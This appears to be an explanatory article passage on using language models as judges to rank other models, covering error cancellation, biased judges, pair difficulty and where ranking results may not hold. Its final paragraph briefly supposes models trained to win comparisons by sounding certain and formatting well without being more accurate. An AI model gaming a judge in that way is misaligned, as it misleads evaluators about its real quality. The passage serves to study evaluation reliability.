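The rankings held up even though about 58% of the compared pairs were non-discriminative. Correcting for style and self-preference changed the rankings only slightly, perhaps because some superficial features are related to accuracy, as in the echo experiment. Using only discriminative pairs cut the misordered share from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, but an evaluator must know the correct answers to select those pairs.

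### Why a ranking can be right when many verdicts are wrong

A judge's random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Suppose model X answers 80% of questions correctly and model Y answers 50%, with independent errors. Then only X is right on 40% of questions, and only Y is right on 10%. If the judge picks the correct answer in 65% of the cases where only one model is right, and guesses on the rest, X wins 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 54.5% of comparisons. After 1,000 comparisons, X will be ahead about 99.8% of the time, even though the judge picks the wrong answer in 35% of the cases where only one is correct.

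Errors that favour one model don't cancel out. The judge with accuracies of 85% and 70% gives X 52% of the wins even though Y is the better model. Collecting thousands more verdicts would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

The accuracy of a ranking also depends on which models the judge confuses. *Pair Difficulty Matters* explains this with the Bradley–Terry model. If two items are equally strong, either verdict is equally likely, and a changed verdict hardly affects the ranking. If one item should win 95% of the time, a verdict for the other has only a 5% chance and moves the scores much more. In the paper's simulations, all the judges agreed with people on 60% of pairs, but the rankings were worse when the judges' errors fell on items that were far apart in strength.

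The paper found similar results when real models ranked school texts by how easy they were to understand. When the order of the texts in each pair was swapped, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across all the tests, consistency on the most widely separated pairs predicted the quality of the ranking well, but consistency on the closest pairs did not. An evaluator validating a judge for rankings should therefore report its accuracy separately for models that are close and far apart in quality.

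A judge's verdicts are much more useful for ranking models than for choosing an answer to one question. Stephan and colleagues found that judges consistently identified the better of two models, but couldn't reliably improve on that model's answers by choosing between the two responses to each problem. It worked better to have the judge model solve the problem too and take the majority answer among the three.

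### Where the ranking result may not apply

Remeli and Hardt's result concerns questions with right answers. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people had voted for the response they preferred. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between a judge's ranking of nine systems and the human ranking was highest, at 0.89, for two judges and was 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. A low correlation means that a judge's preferences differ from the voters', but it doesn't mean that its verdicts are less correct.

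Repeating the test with a second judge gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reached the voters' conclusion on 22 of 23 pairs of systems, and both got the same pair wrong. Requiring another judge to agree with GPT-6 Luna removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but left only eight of the 23 pairs with any conclusion.

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how accurate the models are. The ranking would be the same whether three models answered 2%, 5% and 10% of questions correctly or 70%, 80% and 90%. An evaluator who needs to know whether a model is good enough to use has to check a sample of its answers against the correct ones.

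Closely matched models are also harder to rank. Remeli and Hardt kept only models whose accuracies differed by at least one percentage point. When they included the closer ones on GSM8K, the number of models rose from 27 to 41, and the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

They did not test models trained to win comparisons. On their benchmarks, more accurate models tended to write answers that the judge preferred even when correctness couldn't decide the pair. Training could break that link by teaching a weak model to stop cleanly, format its answers well and sound certain without making it more accurate. An evaluator ranking such models would need to remeasure the judge's errors on their responses, because error rates from older models might no longer apply.
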